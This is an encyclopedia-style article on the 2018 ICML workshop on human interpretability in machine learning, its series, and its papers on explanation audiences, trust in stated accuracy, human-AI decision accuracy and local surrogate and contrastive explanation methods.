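# The 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI 2018)

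## The workshop, its speakers and its series

The 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI 2018) was a one-day research meeting held in Stockholm on 14 July 2018. Its subject was interpretability, or how far a person can understand and use the reasons for a machine learning model's output. WHI was one of the smaller specialist meetings around the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual conferences. Been Kim of Google Brain, Kush R. Varshney of IBM Research and Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge collected 17 papers in *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018).

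In their statement of aims in ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017), the organizers had explained why they thought such a meeting was necessary. Doctors, judges and executives increasingly use models trained on historical data to help them choose treatments, set prison sentences and buy companies. The models that predicted best were often deep neural networks or large ensembles (which pool the votes of many smaller models), and their workings offered, in the organizers' words, "little comfort to decision makers".

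A few terms recur in all of this work. A black box is a model whose workings are kept secret or are too complex to follow. A company may treat its formula as a trade secret, but a network can also be a black box when all of its million weights are published, because users still can't understand how it works. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree, is simple enough for a person to read directly. If a model wasn't designed to be read, an analyst can produce a post-hoc explanation after it is trained. This is often a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature, such as income or age, mattered to one prediction. The analyst can also train and read a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box either for all inputs or only for those near a particular one.

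### The call for papers and the federation

In the call for papers on the workshop's ICML page, the organizers invited full papers, works in progress, position papers and descriptions of open problems. They preferred original work but would also accept good papers that had recently appeared elsewhere. They expected four pages and allowed six, not counting references. Submissions were due on 1 May 2018, and the organizers planned to notify authors on 22 May.

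The proceedings were non-archival, so a paper in them did not count as a formal publication and its authors could still submit it to a journal or a larger conference. They consist of a single index page on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, with links to each paper's own page. Authors can revise those pages, so the index no longer matches the programme exactly. For example, Sara Hooker and colleagues spoke in Stockholm on "Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates". The proceedings now list the same work, the source of the ROAR test, as "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks", with a note that it appeared at NeurIPS in 2019.

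ICML met side by side that summer with IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the two shared three days of workshops from 13 to 15 July. IJCAI's *Workshops* (2018) lists 65 of them. Number 17 was the "Fairness, Interpretability, and Explainability Federation of Workshops", the only entry with sessions on all three days. It joined four meetings with overlapping subjects:

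- WHI itself, in its third edition;
- the fifth Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML);
- the Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI 2018);
- the Workshop on Interpretable & Reasonable Deep Learning and its Applications (IReDLiA 2018).

The federation began on Friday in room K2 and moved to room A3 of Stockholmsmässan, the city's exhibition centre, for the weekend. WHI took place in room A3 on Saturday.

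FAT/ML approached the subject from the perspective of law and policy. In its call for papers, FAT/ML (2018) asked for ways to measure and reduce bias, audit models and make their decisions easier to explain, with special emphasis on causal inference. Some of its questions would also have suited WHI, such as how to use interpretable methods without revealing private information that went into the model. Others were outside WHI's scope, such as whether researchers should take their definitions of fairness from the law. Unlike WHI, FAT/ML considered only papers that had not yet appeared elsewhere.

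### The programme

The workshop had 17 contributed talks and three invited talks of an hour each. The first talk began at 8:30 a.m. and the closing panel at 5:10 p.m. Most contributed talks were ten minutes long, and together they took a little over three hours, about as much time as the invited talks. Under the call for papers, some accepted papers were to be posters, but all 17 were given as talks. The order was loosely thematic. For example, four papers on feature attribution and its reliability were presented in a row after the last coffee break.

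Cynthia Rudin of Duke University gave the first invited talk, "Recent Algorithms for Interpretable Machine Learning". No slides or recording of it seem to be public, but Rudin gave talks with similar titles in the months before and after. Their abstracts are a reasonable guide to the subject, though perhaps not to what she said in Stockholm. In the abstract for *Recent work on Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin (2017) started with the US justice system, where the government pays private companies for black-box predictions. In the abstract for *New Algorithms for Interpretable Machine Learning*, a seminar in Boston five months after the workshop, Rudin (2018) announced work on optimal decision lists and warned that explanations of black boxes can mislead.

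A decision list, or rule list, is a chain of if-then rules that the user reads from the top until one applies. Rudin and four colleagues, among them Elaine Angelino and Margo Seltzer, had developed a method for finding such lists and published it in 2017 and 2018. They called it CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. CORELS takes a table of past cases and a stock of yes-or-no conditions, and searches for the list that minimizes

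error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of one more rule, which the analyst sets. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the algorithm does not have to try them all. Once it can calculate that no list with a certain beginning will beat the best list so far, it drops every list that begins that way. When no candidates remain, the analyst has a proof that no better list exists for those conditions and that λ.

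The group's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. From criminal records in Florida, CORELS produced a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts none. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. In later lecture slides, Rudin (2021) used this comparison to argue against the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, and cited the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. The comparison is good evidence for her argument on tables with a few meaningful columns, but it provides little evidence about images or sound, where a single pixel or sample means nothing on its own.

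Rudin's medical example in the same slides is 2HELPS2B, a readable points score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients. Researchers validated the score on an independent group of 2,111 patients from several centres, and hospitals in Wisconsin and Massachusetts began using it. Rudin, a developer of the score, reports that the hospitals could monitor 2.82 times as many patients, and estimates the savings at $6.1 million in the 2018 fiscal year.

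Barbara Engelhardt, a computational biologist, gave the second invited talk, just before lunch; the programme lists no title for it. The year before, she had helped to organize ICML's computational biology workshop in Sydney. Its subject was the large amounts of genetic and imaging data now available, down to the level of single cells. Scientists in that field often fit a model to learn about the biology and may be less interested in its predictions, so even an accurate model is of limited use to them if they cannot interpret it.

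The afternoon's invited speakers were Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Google, who specialize in data visualization. The programme again gives no title. Wattenberg had already spoken at ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* (2016), whose organizers wanted visualizations of networks in training and in use to confirm designers' expectations and reveal unexpected behaviour.

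Kim, Wattenberg, Viégas and others also had a paper at the main ICML conference that week on testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for explaining a network's output in terms of concepts rather than pixels. An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, and finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from random pictures. This direction is the concept activation vector. The analyst then counts how many zebra pictures, for example, would get a higher "zebra" score if their activations moved slightly in that direction.

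Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, Rudin and Wattenberg made up the closing panel, "Machine Learning that Matters Now". The title seems to allude to "Machine Learning that Matters", a 2012 paper in which Kiri Wagstaff complained that the field had lost touch with problems that matter to the wider world. That afternoon's programme included a paper by Wagstaff on finding interesting items in large image collections. Wallach also contributed to the workshop as co-author of a study of whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it.

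### The series from 2016 to 2020

Kim, Varshney and Dmitry Malioutov of IBM started the series in New York on 23 June 2016. They wrote in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) that it was "a very exciting time" for the subject, because the advances in optimization and statistical inference that had made black boxes possible were beginning to serve interpretable models as well. Nearly the same sentence was still in use for the 2020 edition. *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and Varshney, 2016) lists 24 papers, including ones on the "right to explanation" in European Union law, rules for reading breast scans, the clock-drawing test and rules of musical composition.

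Two of the New York papers took positions that researchers still debate. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton objected that people praised models as interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided the word's several meanings into two groups. The first is transparency, which could mean that a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time, that each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. The second is post-hoc explanation, in words, pictures or comparable examples. On this view, a linear model is not automatically more interpretable than a neural network, because a linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs is also too complex for a person to work through.

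Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin argued for post-hoc explanation in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). A model-agnostic method treats every model as a black box. The analyst trains an interpretable model on the black box's predictions, changes the inputs and observes how the predictions change, or does both. A developer can therefore choose the most accurate model available, replace it later without changing the form of the explanations, and compare two quite different models on the same terms. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that law or ethics may demand an exact explanation in some fields, where an approximate account of a black box may not be good enough. Rudin rejects explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions altogether, on similar grounds.

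Weller joined the organizers for the second edition, held in Sydney on 10 August 2017. *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) lists nine papers, compared with 24 in 2016 and 17 in 2018. The invited speakers were David Sontag, Pang Wei Koh and Tony Jebara of Netflix. Jebara then joined Bernhard Schölkopf, Kim and Varshney on a panel moderated by Weller.

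In the abstract for the talk "Interpretability Through Causality", Jebara argued that a model that predicts well from passive observation may stop doing so once somebody intervenes and changes the inputs. It may also disappoint users who assume the relationships in it are causal. Netflix therefore used causal methods from statistics, such as instrumental variables, in its messaging and marketing. The resulting models could also be simpler, since a causal method can ignore spurious relationships that a purely predictive one would pick up.

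The first three editions had 50 papers between them, too few to be strong evidence of a trend, but the titles show two differences between Stockholm and the earlier workshops. Two of the Stockholm papers deal with contrastive or counterfactual explanations, which explain why the model gave one output and not another, and no title from New York or Sydney does. Stockholm also had two papers that tested explanation methods, one for their robustness and one for the accuracy of feature importance estimates. The closest Sydney paper was by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, on ensembles of decision trees. They showed that the usual importance scores are inconsistent: a change that makes a model rely more on a feature can lower that feature's score. Both New York and Stockholm had papers on rules and trees as readable models.

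The fourth edition did not carry the WHI name. As the organizers explain in ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019), WHI combined in 2019 with a workshop on interactive data analysis systems, and the joint event took place on 14 June. Kim, Varshney and Weller were among its organizers. The early afternoon covered interpretability, with an hour of contributed talks followed by a 75-minute discussion of California's Senate Bill 10, a law on pretrial release and detention, with Solon Barocas and Peter Eckersley.

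The fifth edition of WHI, held online on 17 July 2020, was again a standalone workshop. Kim and Varshney had by then been organizers of every edition, and Weller of all but the first. ICML's listing gives causality as the first of three keywords. The list of topics for Sydney had already included "Causality of predictive models", and Jebara's talk there was almost entirely about causality.

The 2020 workshop did pay more attention to practice. The call from ICML (2020) announced a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice" and asked for work on the needs of particular groups, among them lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals. It kept all ten of the Sydney topics in some form and added experience with deploying interpretability at scale, transparent models for auditing, and interdisciplinary work on transparency. The choice of speakers fits this focus. The organizers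 announced Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and Li Xuchun of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, along with the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and the statistician Donald Rubin. The Sydney panel three years earlier had included only machine learning researchers.

By 2020 WHI was no longer the only place for interpretability research at ICML. *ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery*, a workshop for sciences from physics to medicine, met on the same day as WHI that year. Human in the Loop Learning also continued as a separate event. Its 2020 workshop emphasized learning algorithms that people can explain, and ICML's 2021 listing for it names none of the WHI organizers. The 2026 conference in Seoul had a Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, for research on what the internal components of trained networks compute.

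## Who needs explanations, and what explanations do for them

Five of the workshop's 17 papers dealt with the people who receive explanations. One classifies those people, one argues mathematically that explanations improve their decisions, two describe explanations in practice, and one reports an experiment on trust.

### Six roles around one system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that nobody can say whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They defined six roles that a person or organization can have in relation to a machine learning system, and applied them to scenarios from route planning to a military strike. In their loan scenario, a lender uses a model to estimate an applicant's chance of defaulting, then sets the amount and interest rate accordingly or refuses the loan.

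| Role | Who has it in the loan scenario | What they want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Creators, who build or own the system | The lender or an outside developer, and their staff | How the model works, so that they can improve it |
| Operators, who enter data and receive outputs | Staff who deal with customers | Whether they entered the right data, and what to pass on |
| Executors, who make the decision | Senior staff who set the lending rules | Whether acting on the score leads to good decisions |
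| Decision-subjects, whom the decision affects | The applicant | Why the lender decided as it did, and how to challenge or change that |
| Data-subjects, whose personal data trained the model | Earlier applicants and others whose data the lender obtained | What the system does with their data |
| Examiners, who audit or investigate | Financial regulators and the ombudsman | Why the system gave a past output, and whether it complies with the law |

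(The paper's own list for this scenario has "executors" twice. The second entry, the regulators, clearly belongs under examiners.)

The clerk at the counter is only an operator, because someone more senior has already decided which scores lead to a refusal. The clerk mainly needs an account of a single output, such as which features lowered a score. Tomsett and colleagues call this an explanation, and use "transparency" for information about the model's internals and training data. Creators and examiners need both. Earlier applicants, whose data trained the model, never see an output, so only transparency can help them. One of them might ask the lender to delete her data, but a neural network's weights would stay the same until someone retrained it.

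The interests of these parties clash. The applicant wants to know what would lower the risk score, and the lender wants the score to keep predicting defaults. Some changes, such as paying off a debt, suit both. But an applicant who understands the score can also game it by changing things that affect the score but not the likelihood of repayment. Explanations can also harm third parties. If the lender justifies a refusal by showing the applicant similar borrowers who defaulted, it exposes those borrowers' personal data.

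Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owner give each role a different level of access. Here the owner is the lender, which is a party to the conflict, so the examiners' review matters a great deal. To review a refusal months later, examiners need the explanation that applied at the time. The lender must either store it or be able to recreate the system as it was then, which could be very expensive if the model keeps learning.

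The scheme is hard to apply to medicine. When a doctor uses a diagnostic system, the executor could be the doctor who recommends a treatment or the patient who agrees to it, and Tomsett and colleagues report debating this among themselves. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) use the same pair to argue that roles are too coarse. Doctor and patient both make decisions informed by the model, but they need different explanations because one of them knows medicine. In their view, role schemes confuse a person's job with their expertise. For example, detailed debugging tools are reserved for creators in such schemes, although an auditor who knows less about machine learning may want the same detail.

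Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the field the data come from or the wider social setting. A campaigner against unfair loan refusals may know a great deal about the history of discriminatory lending but nothing about neural networks. Needs range from long-term goals to immediate tasks. Separating knowledge from needs helps someone design an explanation better than the six roles do. The six roles are still simpler to use for finding conflicts like those over the loan, which come from what the parties want and would remain even if the applicant and the lender had the same training.

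### Explanations in teaching and in fraud detection

Education researchers had been showing students the models that described them for decades. In *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning*, Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis (2018) offered the workshop that experience as a starting point. An intelligent tutoring system chooses exercises and hints using a student model, which estimates what a student knows and sometimes feels. An open learner model lets the student see the estimate, and some versions also let the student dispute it. When a student does so, the system shows earlier answers as evidence, and a student who still disagrees can try to change the assessment by answering more questions. In fully editable versions, students can overwrite the estimate directly.

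One example is TARDIS, which coaches young people at risk of unemployment for job interviews. It uses machine learning to rate a user's gaze, voice and gestures in a practice interview with a virtual recruiter, and shows the ratings as pie charts. In a controlled study of 28 students aged 16 to 18, the 14 who saw the charts improved significantly in key behaviours. In an early comparison, students liked the editable version least because they did not trust their own judgment, so more control is not always better.

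These studies measured learning, not understanding of the system. A chart of one's own eye contact is useful feedback even to a student who doesn't know how the software calculated it. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), a later paper on tutoring systems, similarly reports that there is evidence that open learner models help people learn, but no clear account of how they help with interpretability.

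*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes work with the fraud team at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Achmea had trained a model on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, only 129 of which were labelled as fraud. The model combined 100 random forests, each with 500 decision trees, and gave investigators a single score for each policy. They had to check every suspicion by hand, without any indication of where to look.

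Collaris and colleagues built two dashboards from three kinds of explanation. The first adds up how much each feature moved the fraud probability as the policy passed through the trees. The second, partial dependence, plots how the score changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The third is a short set of if-then rules, extracted from the trees and pruned so that they hold for similar policies.

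The three techniques picked out different features as important, which does not prove any of them wrong, since they measure different things. Most of the partial dependence curves, for example, were nearly flat because no single feature had much effect on the score. But the investigators could not combine the results into one coherent account, and they did not notice the problem. The five fraud experts who saw the results were very positive and liked the rules best. Neither they nor the company's data scientists questioned the explanations, "even when provoked". The experts also mistook correlations for causes.

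Collaris and colleagues suspected an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands something better than one does. They had good reason to want more scepticism, because placeholder values such as 9999, which stood in for missing data, could produce a rule that flagged fraud if an illness had lasted less than 50 years. Their study is small, and the evidence they report that the dashboards are useful is these users' opinion. Even so, it gives strong reason not to judge explanations by whether users like them.

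### A theorem about people and models

Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), like Rudin, disputed that interpretability must reduce accuracy. In *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, they argued that in high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision, so the accuracy of the person and the model together is what matters. They analysed this combined accuracy using distributed detection, the theory of how separate sensors should combine their observations when they can send each other only short messages.

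Suppose each case belongs to one of two classes, such as borrowers who will default (class 1) and borrowers who will repay (class 0). The model takes some features of the case and calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those features in class 1 divided by their probability in class 0. It then quantizes the ratio, so the person learns only which of *k* intervals it falls into. The person combines this signal optimally with private evidence about the case.

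In this scheme, a black box has *k* = 2 and outputs only yes or no, while an interpretable model has *k* > 2. The reasoning is that rules and decision trees also sort cases into several groups, and the user can see which group a case is in.

Varshney and colleagues measured the value of a signal by its Chernoff information,

C = −log min Σ pⱼ^(1−λ) qⱼ^λ,

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities of level *j* in class 1 and class 0, the sum runs over all levels, and the minimum is over values of λ between 0 and 1. If both classes produce the levels equally often, the sum is 1 and C is zero. C grows as the classes become easier to tell apart. By a standard theorem, a decision-maker who collects *n* independent observations of this kind can make the probability of error fall roughly as e^(−nC), and no faster.

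The proof compares a fine signal with a coarse one made by merging some of its levels and adding their probabilities. By a standard inequality, the new term in the sum is larger than the total of the terms it replaces, unless the merged levels favoured the two classes in the same proportion. The sum therefore rises, and C, the Chernoff information, falls. The error rate then falls more slowly, so the person does worse with the yes-or-no model.

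An invented example, not taken from the paper, illustrates the size of the effect. A signal has four levels, with probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) in class 1 and the reverse in class 0. Its Chernoff information is 0.117 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Merging the two lower levels into one and the two upper levels into another changes the probabilities to (0.3, 0.7) in class 1 and (0.7, 0.3) in class 0, and reduces the information to 0.087 nats. The decision-maker would then need about a third more observations to reach the same low error rate.

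A lender usually decides on one observation. We can extend the example to this case by assuming that the classes are equally common and that the person's private evidence, like the model's yes or no, is right 70% of the time. With the two-level signal, the person has no way to settle a disagreement with the model, and the pair is wrong in 30% of cases. With four levels, the person can follow the model when it reports the top or bottom level and rely on private evidence otherwise, which reduces the error to 25%. Someone with no private evidence would be wrong 30% of the time with either signal, so the extra levels are useful here because they help people judge when to rely on their own evidence.

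The theorem is narrower than the claim that interpretable models beat black boxes. The printed proof covers only cases where the finer partition subdivides the coarser one, as four levels can subdivide two. Varshney and colleagues write that the other cases need only "additional bookkeeping", but this is too optimistic when the thresholds are evenly spaced. If a model's estimated chance of default is always either 40% or 60%, two levels that meet at 50% separate the groups perfectly, while three equal levels put every case in the middle one and convey no information. The problem disappears if the designer chooses the best thresholds for each number of levels.

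The proof also adds the Chernoff information of the model's signal to that of the person's evidence, which is correct only if the same λ minimizes both sums. The result holds despite this error, because merging levels makes the signal less informative at every λ.

The assumptions about people matter more. Varshney and colleagues assume that the person's evidence and the model's are independent once the class is given, but a loan officer often reads the same application form that went into the model. They acknowledge this limitation and conjecture that their conclusion would still hold without the assumption. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) make the same assumption in their theory of joint decisions, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, and call it idealized. Varshney and colleagues also assume that the person weighs all the evidence perfectly, which the investigators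 at Achmea plainly did not do.

Finally, a black box that reports a score would count as interpretable under this definition, as Varshney and colleagues concede. The theorem is therefore an argument for more informative signals in general, and later evidence on confidence scores supports that broader argument. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. When the confidence was more informative, people with AI advice more often did better than both the AI and their own unaided judgment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) describe a limit on this benefit, even for a rational decision-maker, that depends on how well the model's confidence aligns with the person's own.

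### Stated accuracy and trust

Often all a user knows about a black-box model is how accurate its developers say it is. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach presented an extended abstract at the Stockholm workshop on whether that figure affects trust, and published the full study, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, in 2019. For the first of three experiments, they recruited 1,994 people online. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about the date and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw the model's answer and could switch to it.

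Some participants received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They picked dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so everyone saw identical advice. Halfway through, participants learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

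Before that feedback, people followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60%, 70% or unknown. The effect was clear but modest. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it before the feedback, and about 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

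In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's observed accuracy was either 55% or 100%. When it was 100%, people still trusted a model with a stated accuracy of 90% more than one with 60%, but when it was 55%, the difference disappeared after the feedback. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the observed accuracy in the first half and gave everyone the same advice in the second half. People who had seen the model do well followed its advice more, whatever its stated accuracy. Stated accuracy also mattered, even for a model that had been right only 55% of the time. Yin and colleagues think this is because they compared 90% with 50%, a wider gap than before.

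The participants were laypeople paid small sums to judge strangers' dates, so the results may not carry over to doctors or judges. But they do show that a single number can change how much people rely on a model, even when its advice is the same. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving how people relied on the system.

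Showing people the model itself can even make them worse at catching its mistakes. Yin and colleagues based their design partly on an experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), in which some participants saw a clear model with few features. These participants could predict the model's outputs better but did not follow it more closely. People who saw a clear model were also worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

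### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 74 studies and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. In an analysis of seven clinical cases, Campagner and colleagues found a related "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting errors they could have caught when the AI is much more accurate than they are.

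Explanations can raise accuracy simply by making people agree with the AI more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Adding a written explanation raised accuracy from 61.8% to 63.9%. With explanations, people accepted correct advice more often but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Every group scored below the 75% its members would have reached by always agreeing with the AI.

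Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not the two verdicts agreed. People still took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, whereas the ideal decision-maker in Varshney and colleagues' theorem would have ignored it.

Results in medicine are mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from the language model GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the model's diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses showed no significant gain, and they often followed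 the model when its first choice was wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning may have helped partly by improving the advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect of the reasoning when they looked only at cases where the model did equally well in every format. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists. GPT-4 is now an old model.

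Reviews of clinical research also report mixed results. Of the 13 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that measured performance, five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the prediction, raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

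One reason for the disappointing record may be that participants rarely find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies and found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only ten of them. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did about 0.30 better, though the margin of error included no gain. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

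## How the papers produced explanations

Nine of the Stockholm papers proposed or compared ways of producing explanations. Seven covered methods for explaining a black-box model after training. The other two covered attempts to train models that people can read directly.

### Local surrogates

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, was already a widely used way to explain a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published it in 2016, the year they defended model-agnostic explanation at the first WHI. It fits a simple surrogate model around one case. Suppose a bank's black box has refused a loan applicant. As Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, LIME then works as follows:

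1. It invents a large number of applicants, drawing each feature from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real data.
2. It runs them through the black box and records the predicted probabilities.
3. It gives each invented applicant a weight, which is higher the more they resemble the real one.
4. It fits a weighted linear regression to the probabilities, with a penalty on large coefficients.

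The coefficients are the explanation. If debt has a large positive coefficient, more debt raises the predicted risk for applicants like this one.

The weakness is in the first step, which draws the invented applicants from all over the data without regard to the real one. Distant applicants still somewhat influence the regression, so Laugel and colleagues found that features with a global influence can hide those that matter only near the case. They demonstrated this on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, with a random forest as the black box. The boundary between the classes winds between the crescents, so its slope varies. But LIME's lines for three widely separated points had similar slopes, and one sloped upwards where the nearest stretch of boundary sloped downwards.

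The proposed remedy first finds the nearest decision boundary. It draws points from a growing sphere around the case until the black box classifies one differently. It then samples evenly from a small sphere around that point and fits the surrogate there.

To compare the methods, Laugel and colleagues defined local fidelity. They drew test points from a small sphere around the case and measured how well the surrogate's output separated the points that the black box put in different classes. The scale is AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages were:

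| Data | LIME | LIME with a narrower weighting | Sampling around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Giving less weight to distant points almost solved the problem on the crescents but made little difference on the four real datasets.

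Centring the explanation on the boundary has a drawback, because the boundary may be far from the case. An applicant whom the bank refused by a wide margin would learn what separates borderline applicants from successful ones. This helps if she wants to know how to get a loan, but it may not tell her which features made her own risk so high. The explanation also covers only the nearest boundary, which depends on how the analyst scales income against age.

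The local fidelity scores cannot show how serious this is, because AUC requires points from both classes and so cannot be computed for a sphere that does not reach the boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that the radius can be too small.

Three members of the group later stopped looking for a single right neighbourhood. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) went back to centring the samples on the case and varied the radius. On crescent data, one feature's coefficient was positive in the largest neighbourhood and negative in the smaller ones. They suggested that users look at a range of radii, since a surrogate for a small region can be simple and accurate but applies to few other cases.

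### Contrasts and perturbations

LIME explains why a model gave a particular output, and its explanation may list many features. People who ask why often have a particular alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) used that alternative to shorten the explanation. They call the actual output the fact and the alternative the foil.

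"Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees" explains why a black box predicted one class instead of another, called the foil. The method samples points around the case and labels them with the black box. It then trains a decision tree to separate the foil from all other classes, giving nearby points more weight. The case falls into one leaf of this tree, the fact-leaf. The method then finds the foil-leaf, which is the leaf predicting the foil that is the fewest decision nodes away. It discards the conditions that both leaves share. The remaining conditions on the path to the foil-leaf show what would have to be different for the tree to predict the foil.

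In tests on three datasets with four kinds of black-box model, the explanations averaged 1.33 conditions, although the datasets had 4 to 13 features. The trees' mean fidelity to the models was 0.93 out of 1. The foil was always the second most likely class, which may not be the one a user would ask about.

For three of the four models of the diabetes data, the explanations averaged 0.98 conditions, so at least about 2% of them were empty. This probably happened because the tree disagreed with the black box and put the case itself in a foil-leaf, which left nothing to contrast.

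The diabetes results are doubtful for another reason. All four black boxes have a perfect score, but the best model tested on this dataset in another workshop paper, *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales, 2018), was right only 74.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues count eight features, while van der Waa and colleagues count nine. The ninth may be the diagnosis itself, which would explain both the perfect scores and why the explanations have about one condition. On the Iris flower data alone, the explanations had a mean length of 1.53 and a mean fidelity of 0.93.

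The example dialogue in the paper appears to swap the two species. The system has classified an iris as setosa, and the user asks why it is not versicolor. The system replies that a versicolor would have petals no more than 0.8 cm wide and sepals wider than 3.3 cm. But in the Iris data, setosa has the narrower petals, at most 0.6 cm wide, while versicolor petals are at least 1 cm wide. This may only be a mistake in writing up the example, but a user who knew nothing about irises would not have noticed it.

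In *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018) started from adversarial examples, which are the smallest changes to an input that alter a model's output. They looked for the opposite, the largest changes that leave the output unchanged. Their method gives each pixel a range, chosen so that the classification stays the same for any combination of values within the ranges. The method treats a pixel with a narrow range as important. In a test on 200 animal photographs, few classifications changed even when the researchers greyed out the least important half of the pixels. To simplify the calculation, they treated the network as linear near each image, so some ranges may be too wide. In *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization*, Ikeno and Hara (2018) removed this approximation and got better results on the same test.

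Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, produced sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." Their system collects phrases that typically describe the species being ruled out, checks which one fits the photograph least, and puts it in the negative. Phrases picked at random appeared in people's descriptions of the bird 16.26% of the time, which counts as an error. The best checker reduced this to 7.37%. Hendricks and colleagues state that the text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. The sentence describes how two species differ, but the network may have used something else, such as the background.

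### Models meant to be readable

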